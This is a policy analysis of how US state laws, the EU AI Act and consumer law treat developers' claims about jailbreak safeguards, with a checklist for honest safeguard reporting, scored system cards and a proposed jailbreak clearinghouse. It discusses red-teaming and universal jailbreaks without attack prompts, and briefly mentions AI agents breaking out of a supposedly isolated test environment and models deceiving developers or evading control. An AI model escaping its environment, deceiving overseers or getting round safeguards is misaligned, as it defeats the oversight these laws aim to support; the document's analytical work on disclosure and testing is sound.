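The laws are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose a large developer releases a model on March 1, 2027 and writes in the system card that "no universal jailbreak has been found" for biological weapons. The claim is true, and the company's testers searched thoroughly. On April 1 a researcher privately sends the company a universal jailbreak that works. Nobody has used it to cause harm. The company must decide whether it may repeat the claim and whom it must tell about the jailbreak.

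### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

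A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, how it decides whether its mitigations are adequate before a release, and how it uses outsiders to test them. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report. A system card can serve as this report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework.

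Developers must publish the report when they release a model to any third party, unless the release is mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A trusted access program would therefore usually require a report. OpenAI published the full system card for GPT-5.6 two weeks after the limited preview. Unless the preview was mainly for evaluation, the required summaries were due when it began, though OpenAI could have published them in a shorter document.

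SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a jailbreak success rate, the hours its testers spent or an estimate of residual risk. The company decides whether its summary of "results" includes these. Its own framework also determines how much a model has to change before a new report is due. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, a safeguard around the model, and a framework could easily treat that change as too small to report.

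Much depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The law means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to happen in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
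- the model evades the control of its developer or user

This definition clearly covers claims about biological weapons, but many claims about hacking may fall outside it, because a criminal who directs a model through an attack is arguably overseeing the model. The law's ban on misleading statements therefore might not fully cover the elaborate claims that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 about their cyber safeguards.

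The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available. This baseline is stricter than those in the industry's two jailbreak severity scales, which count other models among an attacker's existing tools.

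Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company could plausibly remove the text of a working jailbreak on these grounds, but it would be harder to justify concealing that the jailbreak exists.

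### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban should cover launch posts and interviews, since it isn't limited to official reports.

The exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely believes the safeguards are unbreakable, but has not asked the people who test them, meets only the good-faith condition.

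Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

On March 1, the developer in the example is legally safe. It would be less safe if its testers had searched for only two hours, since a true statement can still mislead people about how hard the company searched. After April 1, it can't repeat the statement, because the claim would be false and a company that has received the jailbreak can't claim good faith.

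The system card is still online, and the law doesn't settle whether leaving an old statement up counts as making it. A careful company would have written "testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours before launch", which stays true whatever happens later. But quoting that sentence in new marketing in May without mentioning the April discovery would probably be misleading.

SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell anyone about the jailbreak. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its own developer, so a jailbreak that nobody has used doesn't qualify. Incident reports are also exempt from public records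 requests, and the public gets only anonymised annual summaries, due to begin in January 2027.

The company's next transparency report may not mention the jailbreak either, because it will cover the next model. The most likely legal route to disclosure is the company's own framework. If the company promised in that framework to reassess a model after a universal jailbreak, it has to do so.

An employee could also speak up. Developers can't use a contract to stop staff who assess or manage these risks from reporting a substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, according to a California Legislature analysis. It also doesn't cover the outside researcher in the example, who may have signed a bug bounty's non-disclosure agreement.

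### California's laws on auditors

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030. Lawmakers cut that requirement, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists other concessions, including the good-faith exception.

In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that reintroduce auditors on a voluntary basis. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under it, independent verification organisations will assess AI systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Senator McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

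Neither law affects the developer in the example unless it chooses to hire an auditor. If it does, the registry gives readers some protection against an auditor that isn't independent. A developer could presumably also use a registered auditor for the audits that Illinois will require.

### New York's RAISE Act

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares that law's definition of catastrophic risk, its rules on transparency reports and redactions, and its ban on misleading statements, including the exception to that ban.

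It differs from California's law in a few relevant ways. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while California's law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

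Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The office's power to make rules is more important, because it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency.

For now, the result for the example is the same in New York as in California. The company is not allowed to repeat the sentence, and it doesn't have to report the jailbreak, because a jailbreak nobody has used isn't a critical safety incident in either state. But New York's new office could probably require companies to report such jailbreaks by issuing a rule, without new legislation.

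Lawmakers also weakened New York's law. They removed the original bill's requirement for outside audits before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The 2026 amendment then cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

### Illinois SB 315 and its annual audits

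Illinois is the first state to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the later date only for those two duties, which suggests that the ban on misleading statements starts in 2027.

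From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. It is unclear how this would apply to Anthropic's evaluator Faculty, whose owner, Accenture, has business ties with Anthropic. A commercial partnership might not count as a financial interest "in the other party".

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

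State officials can ask for the report too, but the law also gives them only a redacted version, and the company keeps the unredacted copy. An official who suspects that the redactions hide the important part would have to use other legal powers to find out.

The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the law that contains these duties, including its ban on misleading statements. Read literally, this requires the auditor to check whether the company's public claims about catastrophic risk were misleading. An auditor in 2028 could compare the claim "no universal jailbreak has been found" with emails the company had received. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit more narrowly, as covering compliance with the framework requirements. Auditors who adopt that reading might never look at a launch post.

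Illinois's penalties match New York's, with limits of $1 million and $3 million. The General Assembly's earlier draft has the same limits and makes failing to have the audit done a violation in itself. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue.

Wilson Sonsini notes that the federal government hadn't challenged the California or New York laws by July, but thinks the annual audits may make the Illinois law more open to challenge. A June executive order from President Trump favours voluntary cooperation with companies, and the White House accord that followed in September is also voluntary.

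### The EU AI Act

European law covers more models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter goes further than the US state laws on two points. Safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. For each model, the developer must also send the AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and describes the conditions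 under which that justification would no longer hold.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

In the example, April 1 matters more under EU rules than under California's. A signatory has to update its report within a reasonable time if it has grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. The discovery would refute an argument that the risk was acceptable because nobody could find a universal jailbreak, but an argument that jailbreaks would be slow to find and easy to detect might survive. A company that anticipates later discoveries therefore has a reason to make the second argument, which is also the more honest one.

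The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and information, and can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers alone. The Act has no equivalent of California's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

### Consumer-protection law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces an older and broader rule that prohibits deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can make a claim deceptive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

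The FTC's rule against deception has no revenue threshold and no minimum number of deaths, so it could apply to a claim about phishing or malware that SB 53 doesn't cover. It also has no general exception for good faith, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive.

In an FTC deception case over a safeguard claim, the hard part is showing that the claim matters to customers, because misuse safeguards mostly protect other people. Someone who buys a coding assistant may not care whether a terrorist could jailbreak it, though a hospital choosing a supplier might. The FTC also usually can't get a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim unless the company has violated an order or a specific rule. States have their own versions of the law, and some allow penalties for a first violation.

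| Law | Repeating "no universal jailbreak has been found" after April 1 | Telling someone about the jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Violation, up to $1 million | No duty, unless the company's framework creates one |
| New York RAISE Act | Violation, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same, unless the new state office adds a rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | Violation, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same, though an auditor may find it from 2028 |
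| EU AI Act and code | No specific ban on misleading the public | Update the report to the AI Office if the discovery undermines it |
| FTC rule on deception | Violation if the claim matters to customers | No separate duty |

### Complaints and enforcement so far

The best-documented allegation under SB 53 concerns safeguards against a model's own misbehavior rather than misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place before the release.

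OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune, it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has both high cyber ability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods.

The good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's sincerity wouldn't be a defence, although the ambiguity would make that reading harder to prove. If the clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification, but it had no such duty if the clarification only explained the existing meaning. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed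 to enforcing state law, but that doesn't show whether it opened an investigation.

After OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's, sent the company a letter on August 4. They complained that it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter is not an enforcement action, and it concerns a test environment rather than a safeguard against misuse by customers. But it shows that officials will compare a company's description of a protection with what the protection did.

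Under SB 53's definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in. Agents attacked a real company, but there were no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The break-in could still have been reportable if a model used deception to get around OpenAI's own controls in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether that happened. This may help explain why OpenAI later asked for a stronger SB 53.

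The most aggressive case relies on consumer law. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. He accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive-practices law (PPC Land, 2026). Because millions of people use ChatGPT, the total could be far higher than anything available under SB 53, depending on how the court counts violations. These are allegations, and they concern ChatGPT's dangers to its own users more than jailbreaks.

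On September 30 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry may end without an accusation. The European Commission's early enforcement will probably consist of requests for information, which it doesn't have to publish. A lack of public fines so soon after August would therefore be weak evidence that it isn't checking developers' reports.

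### Do these laws only hold developers to their own policies?

Critics say that disclosure laws only require a company to follow rules it wrote for itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that meeting SB 53's low requirements amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

The three state laws require a large developer to have thresholds and mitigations, but they set no minimum for either. The developer is also allowed to weaken both. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, California's SB 53 required only that it publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days.

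The arrangement also discourages precise commitments. An outsider could show that xAI had broken its numerical limit, but could hardly prove that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently" minimize risk. A lawyer advising a company on its next framework would recommend the vaguer wording, and the law gives the company no reason to be more precise.

A related objection is that the ban on misleading statements discourages companies from discussing catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a comment that saying nothing is probably the safest course. This is a real drawback for interviews and blog posts, where a company can choose silence, but a smaller one for system cards, since a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments. The good-faith exception also protects an employee who gives a reasonable opinion that turns out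 to be wrong.

SB 53's honesty requirement is aimed directly at false assurance, and it depends on the facts, whatever a company's own framework contains. A company can follow its framework fully and still break the law by telling the public that nobody has jailbroken its model when somebody has.

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 may do little to deter large developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, which would still have been 0.05%. A lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine, since it could expose internal documents.

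Illinois's audits partly address the critics' concerns. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Auditors will have to report a material deviation if they find that a company skipped tests it promised in its framework. But they have nothing to report under the framework if the company ran all those tests and its safeguards are still poor.

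Two of the newer laws could eventually set a standard that companies don't write themselves. An earlier draft of SB 813 provided for "advanced safety standards" above the legal minimum, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, though developers would have had to volunteer for them. New York's office doesn't depend on developers volunteering. It could, for instance, require large developers to report any universal jailbreak for biological weapons within a few days of its discovery, and to report when they have fixed it.

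## How to report imperfect safeguards honestly

A developer can obey all these disclosure laws without reporting how long testers needed to break its safeguards or how quickly it repaired them. A report needs nine items for outsiders to be able to judge a safeguard. The table gives a weak and an honest example sentence for each item. The examples use invented numbers and describe an invented company that sells a model with biology safeguards.

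| Item | Weak sentence | Honest sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Harms covered and not covered | "Our safeguards prevent dangerous misuse." | "Our classifiers block help with making biological weapons. They don't look for fraud, hacking or help with explosives." |
| 2. Attacker assumed | "They withstand sophisticated attackers." | "We built them to stop one person with a biology degree, $20,000 and two months. We haven't tested them against a government laboratory." |
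| 3. Version tested | "We tested the model extensively before launch." | "Testers spent 300 of their 900 hours on the version now on sale and the rest on an earlier classifier." |
| 4. Testers' hours, skill and access | "Leading experts attacked it for 900 hours." | "Four of our 15 testers had broken a similar system before, and they worked 120 of the 900 hours. None of the 15 could see the classifier's scores." |
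| 5. Universal jailbreaks found | "We fixed every jailbreak that testers found." | "Testers found two, after 40 and 210 hours. We blocked them in two days and nine days." |
| 6. Miss rate | "The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests." | "It missed 13 of 250 plainly worded harmful requests, or 5% (95% interval 3% to 9%), and 40 of 250 disguised ones, or 16% (12% to 21%)." |
| 7. What happens after a break | "We respond quickly to new jailbreaks." | "We aim to block a universal jailbreak within 72 hours. Until then, biology questions go to an older model." |
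| 8. Remaining risk | "We have reduced the risk to an acceptable level." | "A trained biologist who kept trying for weeks could probably get help with some steps of growing a known pathogen." |
| 9. Grounds for withdrawal | "We will take appropriate action if risks change." | "We will switch off biology answers for the public if a universal jailbreak still works a week after we learn of it." |

The interval in item 6 is the range of true miss rates that fit the test result reasonably well, and it depends on how many requests the company tested. One miss in 25 requests is a miss rate of 4%, but the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

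### The order of work

A developer should write some of these lines before it has any results:

1. Before testing, write the lines on harms, attackers and withdrawal, and give a dated copy to an outside reviewer. A company that waits for the results can choose a withdrawal condition that it knows the model won't trigger.
2. During testing, log each tester's hours against the version they attacked, and log every success, including partial ones. Outside testers can then confirm their own entries.
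3. Just before release, rerun every successful attack on the final version and calculate the miss rate. The number of attacks rerun should match the number in the log.
4. Put the nine lines on the first page of the system card, and use the same wording in the launch announcement.
5. After release, date each change to the safeguards, name the lines it makes out of date, and add new jailbreaks as the company fixes them.

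Updates should also cover real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Such a report shows only the minimum amount of misuse, because a company can include only what it noticed.

Item 3 should also cover who uses the model without the safeguards, because few readers would think to ask. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which had weak screening. The setting that turned off the blocking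 also turned off the logging.

Anthropic later used a model to search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from the company's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But a general statement during those 11 months that classifiers protected its models would have been wrong for 50,000 people, and the company's February risk report did not account for them.

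### One claim rewritten

Suppose another invented company announces: "Model X launches with our strongest cyber safeguards yet. Expert testers spent 1,500 hours attacking them, and we fixed every jailbreak they found." An honest version might read as follows, again with invented numbers:

> Model X usually refuses to help people break into computer systems, but a skilled person can get past its safeguards in about a week. The safeguards cover writing malware, exploiting software flaws and attacking live networks, but not scams. We built them to stop criminals who work alone or in small groups for up to a month, and we don't expect them to stop state hackers. Customers in our vetted security program use the model without the classifiers. Twenty testers, six of whom do this work full time, spent 1,500 hours attacking the safeguards, including 400 hours on the version we are releasing. The testers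 could see the classifier's verdicts, which criminals can't. They found three universal jailbreaks, after 35, 60 and 190 hours of work, and we blocked them in two, four and 11 days. Of 400 disguised harmful requests, the safeguards missed 48, or 12% (95% interval 9% to 16%). We expect criminals to get some help from Model X that they couldn't get elsewhere, mostly for attacks on small organisations with weak security. We aim to block any new universal jailbreak within three days, and we will publish its severity and how long the fix took. We will withdraw the model from the public if one works for more than seven days after we learn of it.

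Every statement in the original could be true, even though testers spent 1,100 of the 1,500 hours on versions that nobody can buy. The rewrite is much longer but still fits on one page. It opens with the sentence the company would most want a journalist to read.

### Two system cards scored

The scores below rate how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 report on safeguards, not the safeguards themselves. An item gets 2 if an outsider could check what the developer wrote, 1 if the card gives only some of the detail needed to check it, and 0 if there is nothing to check.

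| Item | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms | 2: names the catastrophes it aims to prevent and the security work it allows | 1: names the kinds of hacking it tests, without a list of what it leaves out |
| Attacker | 1: types of attacker, without their time or money | 2: top experts attacking for several days |
| Version | 1: testers used a copy of the product, but the version in the last round is unclear | 2: states which tests used Opus 4.8 instead |
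| Testers | 1: detailed on access, no hours | 1: hours and access, little on skill |
| Universal jailbreaks | 1: admits them in every UK AISI round, without a count or repair times | 1: reports none, and describes narrower breaks without repair times |
| Miss rate | 1: catch rates without the size of the test set | 1: margins of error for ordinary harmful requests, none for hacking |
| After a break | 1: lists the steps against suspicious accounts, without deadlines | 0: a promise to "move quickly" |
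| Remaining risk | 0: "sufficiently minimize" | 2: separate ratings for known and novel weapons, with doubts |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | 8 | 10 |

Another scorer could easily move either total by a point or two, so the gap between them means little. The items also aren't equally important. An official might care more about the withdrawal item than about the first four combined.

OpenAI deserves the most credit for publishing UK AISI's unfavourable findings and the early success of its own automated attack. Its biggest omission is a description of the remaining risk. Some of the missing numbers may be in the internal report that the card summarises, but outside readers cannot tell which.

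Anthropic was unusually open about the limits of its bug bounty. It reported that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and that identity checks and the short schedule reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. It also disclosed two narrow successes in the public competition, both on simpler tasks. It quoted UK AISI's findings directly, with a warning that the time the institute's testers took doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are relative to other models'.

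Some omissions would have been easy to fix. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had blocked Trajectory Labs' Firefox jailbreak by launch. It could also have reported a miss rate on hacking, with caveats, in one sentence. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. That is a miss rate of 0.7%, though the true rate could be about 2%, and the uncertainty is probably larger because the attempts covered only 41 different flaws. The flag also came after an average of 27 turns, so the model may have done useful work first, and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

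Anthropic's July list of cyber uses to block or allow later supplied the missing information on harms. It also includes topics that the cyber classifiers don't cover, such as scams without malware, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers cover some of these. If the card had included that list, Fable 5 would have scored 2 on the first item.

### Publishing without helping attackers

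The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold prompts, dangerous answers and the topics where a classifier misses the most. Attackers learn very little from hours, counts, repair times or pass marks.

In software security, the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it a limited time to fix the flaw before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional embargo as lasting a few months, during which finders could still privately warn other affected companies.

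This approach needs some changes for jailbreaks. A software update usually closes a flaw for everyone who installs it, but a fix for one jailbreak may leave close variants working on the same model or a competitor's. After fixing a jailbreak, a developer could therefore report that it existed and how severe it was, then publish a general description once other developers have had time to check their own models. It might never publish the full prompt.

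A severity score lets a company tell the public how bad a jailbreak was without explaining how it worked. Companies should publish the number of jailbreaks at each level of their scale. Anthropic's claim that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 would be more useful if the company also published the counts for the lower levels.

When a developer must keep details secret, an outside reviewer can check the redactions. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal review team everything it had redacted, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. An outside reviewer can also disagree publicly. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used non-public material to assess Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low, and concluded that the section didn't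 adequately support it. Neither case concerned misuse by customers, but the method would work the same way there.

### When candor is punished

Anthropic's experience in June could discourage other developers from being frank. When it launched its model, the company wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was likely impossible. Three days later, the government restricted the model over a bypass that Anthropic considered much narrower than a universal jailbreak. As far as the reporting shows, the admission didn't cause the order, but it didn't protect Anthropic from it.

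One reason may be that the general admission that jailbreaks will happen was accompanied by a more comforting statement. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said before launch that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI and others had found no universal jailbreak. Anyone who remembered only that statement could have taken the first reported bypass as proof that the company had been wrong. The general admission also gives officials no guidance on what to do when a jailbreak happens.

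A developer could do better by agreeing with the government before launch on how it will respond to jailbreaks. The plan might allow two weeks to fix a narrow jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, with the model still on sale, but require withdrawal within hours for a universal jailbreak that gives attackers serious help. Officials could still overrule the plan, but they would have to explain why a jailbreak classed as routine had become an emergency.

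Candor can also put a company at a disadvantage, because a developer that reports three universal jailbreaks can look worse than a rival that reports none because it hardly searched. Drug labeling rules reduce this problem by requiring every manufacturer to use the same format. In the United States, a prescription drug's label lists its approved uses, who shouldn't take it and the side effects seen in trials, with the most serious risks in a boxed warning at the top. Competitors' labels list side effects too, so a long list doesn't single out one manufacturer.

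A safeguard label would go out of date faster than a drug label, because attackers adapt in response to it and developers change their classifiers within weeks. A drug's side effects don't respond to its label, and the pill on sale is the one that patients took in the trials. A safeguard label would therefore need a date and a list of changes since then. The Food and Drug Administration also approves the wording of drug labels, but no agency does that for system cards. Until one does, a shared form would depend on developers adopting it together.

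### Hedges that protect only the writer

Developers can respond to criticism by adding warnings until none of their statements can be held against them. "No safeguard is perfect" is true of every product, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two. Drug labels routinely carry a similar standard warning, that side-effect rates in trials may not match those in practice, and regular readers learn to skip it.

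A statement about safeguards fails a simple test if a rival company could publish it unchanged. OpenAI's remark that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist "for any model" fails because it covers rivals' models too. Anthropic's expectation that Fable 5's safeguards would survive several days of expert attack passes.

Developers could also open each new system card with the hedged predictions from the last one and report what happened. If a company had said ten times that a universal jailbreak was unlikely within a month of launch, and testers had found one in six of those cases, readers would know how much to trust the next such prediction.

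Anthropic has done something like this once. After discovering the contractor gap, it raised the risk rating in its February report from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. It also wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This hedge is useful because a specific failure prompted it and it raised the company's own estimate of the danger.

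### A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

Even an honest developer can report only the jailbreaks that reach it, and it has a reason to grade them gently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to receive and grade them instead. It would have four jobs:

1. Accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are.
2. Grade each one on a published scale that all the leading developers helped to write, with outside specialists checking whether the dangerous answers are real.
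3. Alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo while they fix the problem.
4. Pay and credit the finder, help them publish once the embargo ends, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, is an example to follow for flaws in AI safeguards. No single company controls a report made there or can keep it secret indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities took a first step towards an AI version by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

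The clearinghouse's main advantage is that items 5 and 7 of the checklist would come from a source other than the developer. Its weaknesses are practical. Developers would fund the rewards and help write the scale, so they could underfund the clearinghouse or argue for lenient grades. A store of working jailbreaks for every major model would attract thieves. For open-weight models, there is often nobody who can install the fix.

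The statistics would also need careful reading. If 1,000 people attack one model and ten attack another, the first will probably collect more reports even if its safeguards are stronger. Publishing only the counts would penalize the developer whose model got the most scrutiny. The clearinghouse would have to estimate how much effort went into attacking each model, as FAR.AI does with its costs per jailbreak.

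Until the new body is in place, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each company to keep its reporting channel open all year and let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. They also want a company's leadership to sign off whenever the company overrules an independent expert's grading on appeal, and the number of overrulings to appear in published statistics. Those statistics would show if a company habitually downgraded jailbreaks of its own models.
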